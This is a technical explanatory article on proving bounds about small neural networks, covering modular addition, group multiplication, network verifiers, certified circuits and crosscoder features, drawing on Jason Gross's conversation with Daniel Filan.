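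Researchers may therefore fail to shorten the proof for reasons other than a lack of understanding. As with the OV circuit, the mathematical methods may be too weak, or there may be nothing about the noise to understand. In his February 2024 talk, Gross asked whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise. A year later, he told Filan that researchers had definitely found the "bulk structural properties" of the networks that find a maximum. He said they might still be missing subtle details about which coincidences of random numbers keep the noise from growing larger. A list of these coincidences might shorten a proof, but few people would say it helped them understand how the network finds a maximum.

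For most purposes one can leave the noise out. When Gross and colleagues zeroed another small part of the QK circuit, which depends on a token's position in the sequence, the average accuracy of the 151 networks rose from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. An explanation of how the networks do the task can ignore this part without losing anything a person would want to know. A proof still has to account for it, because the theorem is about the network with all its weights. An explanation can therefore be good enough for people and still fail as a proof. So although a strong bound is good evidence that an explanation is right, a weak bound is much poorer evidence that it is wrong.

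### Removing or sampling the noise

Gross and Filan discussed three possible remedies, one of which Filan had proposed. The most direct is to fine-tune the network (train it a little further) so that weights with no useful effect shrink towards zero. Gross was advising projects on this in early 2025. A proof about the fine-tuned network does not apply to the original, so this remedy only helps someone willing to use the altered network instead. Gross thought using the altered network might be acceptable where the stakes are extremely high. Without such changes, he did not expect anyone to prove much about large models beyond what they could by running them on the data and merging a few nearly identical cases.

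*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach, training networks to keep working when their weights change at random. One of its theorems bounds the average loss on new data under such changes, provided that the network was trained with stronger random changes than it later faces. The bound is the average loss in training plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. The theorem covers an average over many random changes, but a proof of the kind discussed here needs the worst case for noise already in the weights. A network trained this way might leave more room for worst-case errors, but the theorem does not show this.

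Fine-tuning cannot remove all the noise, because some of it is a side effect of useful parts of the network. A vector that matters for one task may overlap slightly with a vector that matters for another, and setting either one to zero would destroy something the network needs. For this kind of noise, Gross suggested derandomisation, replacing a random arrangement that works on average with a systematic one that works for a known reason.

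Gross's example was a collection of random vectors in a space with many dimensions. Almost all pairs of such vectors are nearly at right angles, so they hardly interfere with one another. But to confirm this for a particular collection, a checker has to compare every pair, which for 50,000 vectors means about 1.25 billion comparisons. He said that doing it substantially faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If the vectors instead follow a formula that limits their overlap, the checker only has to confirm that each vector fits the formula, which takes 50,000 checks. This regularity would shorten the proof without giving any of the vectors a meaning. Gross offered the idea as a direction for research, and whether a trained network can be rearranged in this way without losing accuracy is a separate question.

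Filan suggested computing only some randomly chosen entries of the product of the four matrices and checking that they are small. A checker can compute each entry by passing a single row through the factors one at a time, which takes about 2,080 multiplications in the small network. This avoids multiplying the middle two matrices in full, which Filan thought the checker might need to do.

If 300 randomly chosen entries are all below some limit, one can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of all entries exceed it. This may be enough for a bound on average accuracy. Each entry of the QK table concerns one pair of tokens, and any given pair affects fewer than one in a thousand sequences of four numbers, so even 40 bad entries would affect at most about 3 percent of sequences. It would not be enough for a guarantee against rare disasters, because the sample could easily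 miss a single bad entry.

Sampling would save no work in the small network, because computing 300 entries separately takes about 624,000 multiplications, while multiplying out the whole table takes 262,144. But the number of samples needed for a given level of confidence does not depend on the table's size. With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and 300 samples would still support the same statement about the share of large entries.

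Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for a collaborator on it. One complication, he said, is that the same matrix can appear in several paths through a network, so whoever combines the results has to decide whether to sample each path separately or share samples between them, and then work out what the samples imply for the output. He thought that even the most naive version might work, but he had not gone through the details. The theorem would also be of a different kind, because it would hold with high probability over the choice of samples. A more radical option is to assume that the leftover weights behave like random numbers until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 study, takes this approach.

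## Proofs for networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

The networks that find a maximum have no MLPs, so Gross and colleagues did not have to deal with the nonlinear functions that can turn a longer proof into the brute-force proof. In two follow-up studies from late 2024, Gross and other collaborators examined small networks in which a layer of ReLUs does the main part of the computation. One set adds numbers as on a clock face, and the other combines reorderings of five objects. Other researchers had already explained both kinds of network, sometimes in conflicting ways, so the studies could also compare the proofs that different explanations lead to.

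### The layer that earlier explanations left closed

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. On a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, 40 + 30 = 11. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that take two such numbers, a and b, and return a logit for each possible answer c. They fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, so the only nonlinear part is an MLP with 512 neurons. Each neuron adds a contribution from a to one from b, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each c.

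Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues (2023) called the whole procedure the "pizza" algorithm:

1. The network places each number on a circle, with the number a at angle ka. The frequency k is a multiple of 2π/59, so the 59 numbers are evenly spaced. The network does this for a handful of frequencies at once. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, these were 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59.
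2. It averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies at angle k(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.
3. The MLP doubles the angle, which gives k(a + b).
4. The network compares the doubled angle with the angle kc of each possible answer.

The result is

logit for c = sum over k of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The last cosine is largest when c is the right answer.

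For the third step, Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every pair of inputs and saw that the angle doubled, but they did not explain how a layer of ReLUs could double an angle. Nanda and colleagues (2023), who had described a similar "clock" algorithm, had not explained the MLP either. Saying that the MLP doubles the angle takes only a few words, but it did nothing to shorten a proof, because a checker still had to run the MLP on all 3,481 pairs to confirm it.

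### The layer as a sum of boxes

Yip and colleagues found three regularities in the weights. Most neurons respond almost entirely to a single frequency, and their output weights follow the same frequency. Each neuron also has an input angle, φ, and an output angle that is almost exactly 2φ. Finally, the input angles of neurons that share a frequency are spread around the whole circle.

A neuron with frequency k and angle φ therefore contributes to the logit for c, apart from a factor that all these neurons share,

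w × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

where w is a weight specific to the neuron. To get the logit, the network adds up these terms for many values of φ. This is how people estimate the area under a curve by hand: they draw a row of boxes, each as high as the curve at one point, and add up the areas of the boxes. Here each neuron supplies one box, with w as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches the exact area:

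∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the full circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the cosine from the pizza algorithm, so the formula explains how ReLUs can double an angle.

In an earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) argued against the view that neurons are merely on-off switches that test for features. A single neuron in this network has an angle and a width, but it doesn't detect a feature such as "the sum is even", and the result comes from the whole row of boxes, one per neuron.

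### The error bound and its cost

A checker has to confirm that the actual boxes' total area is close to the exact area, without adding the boxes up again for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU using the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear and contributes nothing to the integral, so they bound the error for the |x|/2 term.

The curve for this half never rises or falls by more than 2 units per unit of φ, whatever a, b and c are. If a box takes its height from the curve at one point, the curve at a distance d from that point can differ from the height by at most 2d. Adding up these differences across all the boxes gives

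error ≤ 2 × sum over neurons of ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx

where each integral runs over the width of one box. For a box of width u with its angle in the middle, this comes to u²/2. The formula contains only the angles and widths, so the checker evaluates it once, with a few steps per neuron, and the limit holds for every input and every answer. A second sum of the same length allows for output angles that are not exactly 2φ.

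Running the MLP on every input takes about 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128, where 3,481 is the number of inputs and 128 is the length of the network's internal vectors). Yip and colleagues aimed for a number of steps that grows in proportion to the number of MLP weights plus the number of inputs, a sum of about 69,000. Gross told Filan that they got down to roughly this.

The table compares the resulting limits with the errors that Yip and colleagues found by trying every case. Both are expressed as fractions of the integral's average size. A limit of 1 would be vacuous, because assuming that the integral is always zero would do as well.

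| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's output frequency matched its input frequency. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of those frequencies, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median limit was 47 percent of the integral's average size.

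These results don't yet prove anything about the network's accuracy, because the limit covers only the error of the integral. It leaves out several smaller terms, including the MLP's bias, the path that bypasses the MLP, and what the linear half of the ReLU contributes in the real network. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the logits that includes every term as future work.

The omissions matter because the pizza formula doesn't fit the network's logits especially well. It accounts for 86 percent of their variation, while the simpler formula without the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| accounts for 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. This second frequency raises the right answer's logit when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza formula gives almost the same logit to every answer. They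 found the gap with an ordinary regression. The error limit could not have revealed it, because the limit did not cover the terms that cause the gap.

### Why the limit is loose

The proven limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors because the formula assumes that every box errs in the same direction. In the network, some boxes overestimate the curve and others underestimate it, so most of the error cancels.

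The main network has roughly 116 neurons for frequency 12, with an average gap of 0.054 between neighbouring angles. If the boxes were all this wide and centred on their angles, the formula would still allow an error of 116 × 0.054²/2 ≈ 0.17, a fifth of the integral's average size of 0.85, even though the actual errors would cancel almost completely. The real angles are far less regular. Their gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as the average gap, as expected for points scattered at random.

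Gross told Filan that he and his collaborators know which points the network has picked, but not how these points give such a good approximation. He used this as his example of a stalled proof exposing a gap in his understanding. Yip and colleagues give a different explanation, which would again be a gap in mathematical methods. They write that the bounds are loose because "we don't completely understand numerical integration", and that they know of no efficient way to compute how the errors cancel.

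A rough calculation suggests there is also something to learn about the network. With 116 boxes of equal width at random angles, the error would typically be about 0.3 of the integral's average size. The network's error is 0.05, which is probably not luck. Training may have matched the widths of the boxes to the uneven gaps between them, and a proof could use such a match if someone found it.

Research on how these networks learn might help with this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* divides their training into one memorisation stage and two generalisation stages, driven by competition between reducing the loss and keeping the weights small. A tighter bound, though, would require explaining specifically why the errors of neighbouring boxes tend to have opposite signs.

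### The same compression as a symmetry

Gross gave Filan a second explanation, without boxes, of how the proof saves work. An integral over a full circle is the same wherever one starts, so reading off a different answer c has the same effect as shuffling the neurons and adjusting the inputs to match. One can therefore move everything that depends on c out of the MLP and back to the inputs.

The symmetry would be exact if a frequency had 118 neurons with equal widths and evenly spaced angles. Increasing a + b by one would then shift every neuron's input angle by a multiple of 2π/118, so the neurons would take the same 118 values in a different order. A checker could therefore get the result for every value of a + b by doing the calculation for one.

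Yip and colleagues give the general version in an appendix. They measure each neuron's angle from k(a + b)/2 instead of from zero and call the new angle θ. The contribution of one frequency to the logit for c then becomes

cos(k(a + b − c)) × ∫ g(θ) × cos(2θ) dθ

apart from a constant. Here g stands for the nonlinear function that the neurons compute. It may depend on a − b, but not on c, so c appears only in the first cosine. If the integral is positive, the right answer gets the highest logit, and a checker doesn't need to know anything else about g. The derivation therefore applies to many nonlinear functions besides ReLU. (The appendix gives the condition as g never being negative, which is not enough. The function 1 − cos 2θ is never negative, but it makes the integral negative. Gross gave Filan the right condition, that the integral must be positive.)

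The proof needs the symmetry under either description. Gross said that if one looks closely at the proof that the integral has the right value, it runs through the same symmetry argument. But the symmetry is only approximate for the real neurons, because turning the circle moves a neuron to an angle where there may be no other neuron. The checker needs a limit on the resulting error, and Yip and colleagues got theirs by treating the neurons as boxes. The computation itself uses a list of angles and widths, and it would run in the same way whatever anybody called them. (Whether having two descriptions of one structure undermines the idea of naming it is a separate question.)

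Filan objected that these tasks are symmetric by design, while language is not. Gross replied that the symmetry in modular addition has simpler components, which he would expect to find in language too. Some details of an input don't matter, and the network treats inputs that differ only in those details the same way. He gave the example of two synonyms, which a proof can handle as a single case if the network treats them alike.

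### Group multiplication and its three explanations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of reordering three cards also form a group. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so order matters in this group, unlike in modular addition.

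In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Their networks take two reorderings, x and y, which can be paired in 14,400 ways, and have to predict the reordering that results from combining them. Each neuron adds a weight for x to a weight for y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each possible answer z.

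Two explanations of such networks already existed. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix, such that multiplying the matrix of x by the matrix of y gives the matrix of the combined reordering. According to this explanation, the ReLUs carry out the multiplication, and the output weights turn the product back into an element of the group. It does not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices, so the nonlinear step is again a black box.

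Stander and colleagues (2024) instead explained the networks by cosets, which are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In S₅, a typical block contains the 24 reorderings that move one particular object to one particular place. They found that each neuron's weights are nearly constant within such blocks. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the right answer is in a certain block. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the logits of answers outside that block relative to those inside it. Many neurons together single out the right answer. This explanation doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when its inputs don't cancel, or mention the bias that the network adds to each logit.

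Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set after the usual symbol for an assignment of matrices to group elements. In the main case for S₅, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For four objects, it is the four corners of a tetrahedron. In the networks that fit their explanation, each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the ρ-set, all 25 pairs occur, and all the neurons share one further vector, a.

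Changing x or y only rearranges the five vectors, so it changes which neuron does each part of the calculation but leaves the total the same, much as turning the circle does in modular addition. The logit for z therefore depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ is the group operation and x⁻¹ is the inverse of x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct.

A smaller case shows why the right answer gets the highest logit. Suppose there are three objects, and the vector a assigns them the numbers 5, 2 and 1. Moving an object to the place of one with a lower number adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two numbers, and moving it to the place of one with a higher number adds none. ReLU computes this penalty. The logit for z is, up to a constant, minus the total penalty for the combination above. The right answer leaves everything in place, so its penalty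 is 0. Swapping the first two objects gives a penalty of 3, and any other reordering also gives a positive penalty because it moves at least one object down. The argument works for any three different numbers, so it doesn't require knowing why the network learned these ones.

Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's input weights fit the ρ-set description if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions. The ρ-set explanation adds how a neuron's output weights match its input weights, and how the neurons together make up a complete set of pairs. These relations produce the symmetry that makes the proof shorter.

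The ρ-sets also explain why networks trained on S₅ learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled researchers. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common type and ten for the rare one, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### What each explanation yields as a proof

To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues use a program with four steps:

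1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other answer in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, find a limit on how much the logits of the real network can differ from those of the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. On those inputs, the real network must also be right.

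Because of the symmetry, the idealised ρ-set network has the same lead on every input, so the second step needs only one run of that network. The program also checks that the vectors it receives form a ρ-set.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100 percent and took 2.20 seconds per network. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent. This average is misleading because most bounds were either close to 100 percent or zero. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks.

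A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The right answer does score highest in the proof's idealised network, but its margin is much smaller than the proof's upper bound on the difference between the idealised and real networks. The coset explanation leaves out the networks' bias, but removing the bias from the networks did not help. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, and that the coset explanation contains real observations despite its score of zero. They report no separate proof from the matrix explanation. That explanation treats the nonlinear step as a black box, so a checker would have to run the step on the inputs anyway.

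A speed-up of about three times is modest, but it should increase with the size of the group, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of elements for brute force and with the square for the ρ-set proof.

The comparison also showed a weakness in a more common way of testing explanations. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions, which change part of a network to see how its output changes. For example, reversing the sign of one of the two inputs to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it intact. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The interventions still had the same kinds of effect, so their results were consistent with the coset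 explanation even where it was false. The attempt at a proof, however, showed how much the explanation left out.

A later study makes this control case less clear-cut. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained on modular addition all use the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, even if their neurons look different. The exact theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number below 15. McCracken and colleagues report that neurons activate only on "approximate cosets". If they are right, networks trained on addition modulo 53 may have an approximate version of the coset structure after all, and the intervention results may reflect that structure.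 A proof would still need error terms to account for the approximation.

### The idealised algorithm and the actual network

Gross told Filan that interpretability explains both how it is possible to compute the answer at all and how a particular network comes to compute it in the way the researchers claim. In the work on groups, the argument about ρ-sets explains the first. It is short, a person can follow it, and it would hold for any network with exactly the right weights. To explain the second, researchers have to put an upper bound on the difference between the idealised network and the real one. Filan, who managed Wu's research on the project, remembered much of this work as incredibly tedious. Gross agreed that it was fiddly and somewhat lacking in insight.

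The second part takes up nearly all of the length, as in the proofs for finding a maximum. Checking the idealised network takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons times 120, the number of elements in S₅. Computing the limit on its difference from the real network takes a number proportional to the number of neurons times 120². A looser limit would need only as many steps as the first part.

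Gross said, however, that the error-bounding methods he developed for finding a maximum turned out to be exactly the same for group multiplication and modular addition, though he had suspected they were specific to the maximum task. He expects them to work for almost any network that multiplies matrices. Filan compared bounding the error to running experiments on a hypothesis, but Gross thought it was more like the statistical tests that come afterwards, which are somewhat annoying but much the same whatever the hypothesis.

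This division complicates using proof length to measure understanding. Once the idealised part takes up a negligible share of the proof, understanding the algorithm better can hardly shorten the proof, although it may still tighten the bound by bringing the idealised network closer to the real one. Gross made a similar point about modular addition, where the proof is already close to the minimum length needed to look at every weight and every input. He said there may be more to understand about how such an algorithm is possible, but the main obstacle now is establishing that the network matches the explanation. The facts that would shorten or tighten this part of the proof are about how particular weights differ from their ideal values, and most of them probably don't correspond to human concepts.

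### Gaps that failed proofs exposed

When the proof gave no useful bound for about half of the networks, Wu and colleagues discovered that their explanation did not cover them. All 100 networks fit both earlier explanations' descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions did not reveal that the networks differed.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found two common deviations, either of which breaks the symmetry. In some networks, the vector a was not the same for all neurons. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Forty-five networks had at least one of these deviations, and the other 55 had an average bound of 91.7 percent. The average for all 100 networks was 50.4 percent, which is 55 percent of 91.7, so the 45 that deviated must have contributed almost nothing.

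This is better evidence for Gross's claim that proofs require understanding than the failures in the study of finding a maximum, because researchers could see the deviations in the weights. In the earlier study, the main sign of a gap in understanding was the failure to shorten the proof. The networks in which *a* varied also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

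The program checks that a is constant and that the neurons have the right coefficients, so it necessarily fails on the deviating networks. This evidence is limited because nobody has shown that these networks have no short proof of another kind. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum with fewer terms, as the networks for modular addition approximate an integral. In the networks where a varies, the versions of a lie in a single plane. Either regularity might lead to a new proof.

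Wu and colleagues needed human judgment for some of the steps in finding the ρ-sets. They guessed one of the main relations between the weights by analogy with modular addition, and Gross said that the symmetry Yip had discovered there inspired the work on groups. Most of the other steps were standard operations: fitting matrices by regression, checking that they have rank one, and sorting vectors into clusters. Once they had settled the general form of the explanation, a program could find the matrices, the ρ-set and the vector a for each of the 100 networks.

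## Proofs built from parts found by machine

Algorithms can help build proofs even when people have not already settled the form of the explanation. Network verifiers construct proofs without starting from an explanation, circuit-discovery programs choose which parts of a network to keep, and crosscoders learn features that could serve as the cases of a proof.

### Interval propagation and case splitting

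Filan described the state of the art before compact proofs as basically interval propagation, to which Gross added case analysis. Interval propagation passes a whole range of inputs through a network instead of a single input. Take a network with one input x and two neurons, which returns

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a verifier has to show that the output stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Both x and −x lie in that range, so each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too weak to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 here. The calculation treats the two neurons separately, so it ignores the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive.

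Case splitting recovers this fact. The second neuron gives 0 when x is zero or more, the first gives 0 when x is negative, and the output is at most 1 in both cases. These two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. The verifier splits the range where the neurons switch on or off, and nobody has to notice that the network computes an absolute value.

With more layers, the method either gives a looser limit or takes more computation. Suppose a second pair of neurons does the same to the first output minus 0.5, and a third pair does the same to the second output minus 0.25. The true maximum falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, but the interval limit stays at 2. That limit is twice the true maximum after one layer, four times after two and eight times after three. Splitting on every pair of neurons gives the exact maximum, but the number of cases doubles with each layer.

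Modern verifiers reduce both problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that α,β-CROWN won. This program keeps upper and lower limits that are linear functions of the input, rather than a fixed range. In the example, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two limits cancels x and proves that the output is at most 1 without any split. The program adjusts its limits by numerical optimisation and splits a case when the limits are still too weak. As with the factors of 8,633, a checker can confirm the result without knowing how the program found it.

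Verifiers differ in where they split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool, PyRAT, which splits on the inputs of small networks but on individual ReLUs in larger ones. PyRAT's developers say it will always reach an answer for ReLU networks, given enough time.

The limiting resource is time. In the 2026 contest, the time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. A typical problem is to prove an image classifier's local robustness around one image, given a limit on how far each pixel may change. Brute force is hopeless even here, because for an image of 784 pixels there are 2⁷⁸⁴ cases in which every pixel changes by the full amount, up or down, and those cases alone are too many to check. Ladner and colleagues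 still call network verification an open problem.

They also had to handle the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly, but near a boundary the verdict can still depend on how particular software rounds.

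These proofs are feasible because most neurons stay on, or stay off, throughout a small enough region. The network is then close to linear in that region, which leaves few cases to check. This is a regularity in the sense of structural understanding, but it is specific to the neighbourhood of one image, and a program finds it again for each new image. Covering a hundred images takes a hundred proofs, which together don't establish how the network treats the images in between.

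### Circuits with certificates

A verifier can also test an explanation that another program proposes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that supposedly account for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the other parts (replacing their values) and comparing the circuit with the full network on sample inputs. Small changes to the inputs or the replacement values can make the two disagree, so the paper defines guarantees that cover continuous ranges of both.

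In the formulas below, G is the full network, C is the circuit, r stands for the activations given to the remaining parts, and δ is the largest difference allowed.

- **Input robustness:** |C(z, r) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region around some chosen images, with r fixed.
- **Patching robustness:** |C(x, r) − G(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen image x and every r that the remaining parts can produce on inputs from a region.
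- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses.

Patching robustness is a restricted form of pessimal ablation. The worst case ranges only over activations that can occur on inputs from the region.

Hadad and colleagues explain the four senses of minimality with a toy network of six parts. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines its parts' outputs by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network returns x₂.

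| Sense | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | x₂ |

(Their own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five parts, but that circuit is already locally minimal.)

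The last two circuits in the table both compute x₂. One reads it directly, and the other recovers it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both are faithful and neither has an unnecessary part, but they imply different explanations of how the network arrives at x₂.

The main search algorithm is greedy:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Working from the last layer towards the first, pick the next part and check whether the circuit would still meet the guarantee without it.
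3. Remove the part if it would, and keep it otherwise.
4. Stop after trying every part once.

For the check in the second step, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. The search needs one check per part, and it ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks that circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when a circuit has to meet both robustness guarantees, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. A faster search by repeated halving needs only about log₂ n checks for n parts, but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

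Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth (TaxiNet) uses runway images to estimate a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The parts are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. A convolutional filter scans an image for a local pattern. They ran the greedy search twice on each of at least 100 batches of three images, once with the verifier and once with a check on the three images alone. The table gives averages for input robustness.

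| Network | Parts | Kept without verifier | Share of these circuits that are robust | Kept with verifier | Time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

(The paper gives the MNIST network 31 neurons, but the layers it lists add up to 34.)

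Without the verifier, the search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The circuits found with the verifier were all robust by design, because that search removes a part only when it has a certificate. The more informative finding is that these circuits were at most about three parts larger than those found without the verifier.

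This holds only for small regions. In the MNIST results above, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The circuits certified for patching robustness on CIFAR-10 also kept most of the network, with 65.6 of the 72 filters.

For the classifiers, the certificates also cover only the logit of the correct class, so a circuit could match that logit and still rank another class higher. When Hadad and colleagues required every logit in the MNIST network to match within 4, the certified circuits kept 28.1 neurons.

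None of this shortens a proof about the network. To certify a circuit, the verifier has to analyse the full network and the circuit together, which takes more work than analysing the network alone. A circuit might save work overall if it were then used to prove many other properties, but the experiments only certify that the circuits agree with the network.

The search can find a circuit, and the verifier can certify it, without anyone interpreting what the circuit means. The program identifies neurons and filters by their position in the network. Hadad and colleagues used human judgment earlier, when they chose neurons and filters as the units, partly because people find them easier to interpret. They also examined a few circuits afterwards. For a picture of a bird, the certified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the other circuit lacked, and this filter responded strongly in the part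 of the image where most of the disturbance lay. They suggest, as an informal illustration, that the filter may help stabilise the circuit, but the certificate's validity doesn't depend on this suggestion.

### Features as the cases of a proof

A crosscoder describes a network's activations at several layers with a single list of features. Each feature has a vector for each layer and a strength on each token, and most features have zero strength on any given token. Multiplying each feature's vector for a layer by the feature's strength and adding up the results should roughly reproduce the activations at that layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out how to turn such a description into a proof and tests parts of the plan on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The main crosscoder has 1,536 features.

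Crosscoders are attractive because they could help automate proof writing. People had to write the earlier proofs by hand, but a general recipe based on crosscoders could apply to any network with a trained crosscoder. Gross told Filan that the crosscoder's output gets one close to a proof "basically fully automatically".

The proof contains the feature strengths for every data point. Producing them means running the network on all the data, but this work, like training the crosscoder, doesn't count towards the proof's length. The checker then does three things:

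1. It converts the strengths into activations at the last layer and calculates the loss (the network's average error) that would follow if the crosscoder were exact.
2. It converts them into activations at the first layer and measures how far these are from the real inputs.
3. It limits how far the real activations can drift from the crosscoder's description on the way from the first layer to the last.

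The third step uses the inequality

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + ‖f(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

Here u is the list of feature strengths, Dₗ is the matrix that turns it into activations at layer l, f is what the network does between the two layers, and K is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. The term with K is a form of interval propagation and has the same weakness. If K were 2 at each of four layers, the bound on an initial error would grow sixteenfold.

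The other term measures how badly the crosscoder predicts the effect of one layer. Calculating it separately for every data point would mean running the layer on all the data, which is the work the proof is supposed to avoid. The plan is to pass each feature through the layer on its own and add up the results. The features then replace the data points as the cases of the proof, and their number stays at 1,536 however many stories the data contain. (The crosscoder's training set has 2.1 million.)

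Adding up the results for each feature would be exact if the layer were linear, but ReLU is not. Suppose feature A adds 3 to a neuron's input and feature B subtracts 2. Treating them separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, while together they give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. A proof that treats features one at a time therefore has to bound the error from ignoring their interactions.

At each neuron, the method treats the feature with the largest contribution as dominant and the others as sources of error. Changing the input of a ReLU by 2 changes its output by at most 2, so B can cause an error of at most 2 here. But any feature might be dominant and any other might be a source of error, which makes 1,536 × 1,535, or about 2.4 million, pairs. Gross estimated that the proof requires as much computation as running the network once, multiplied by the square of the number of features. Doubling the number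 of features would roughly quadruple the computation, but more data would not add any pairs.

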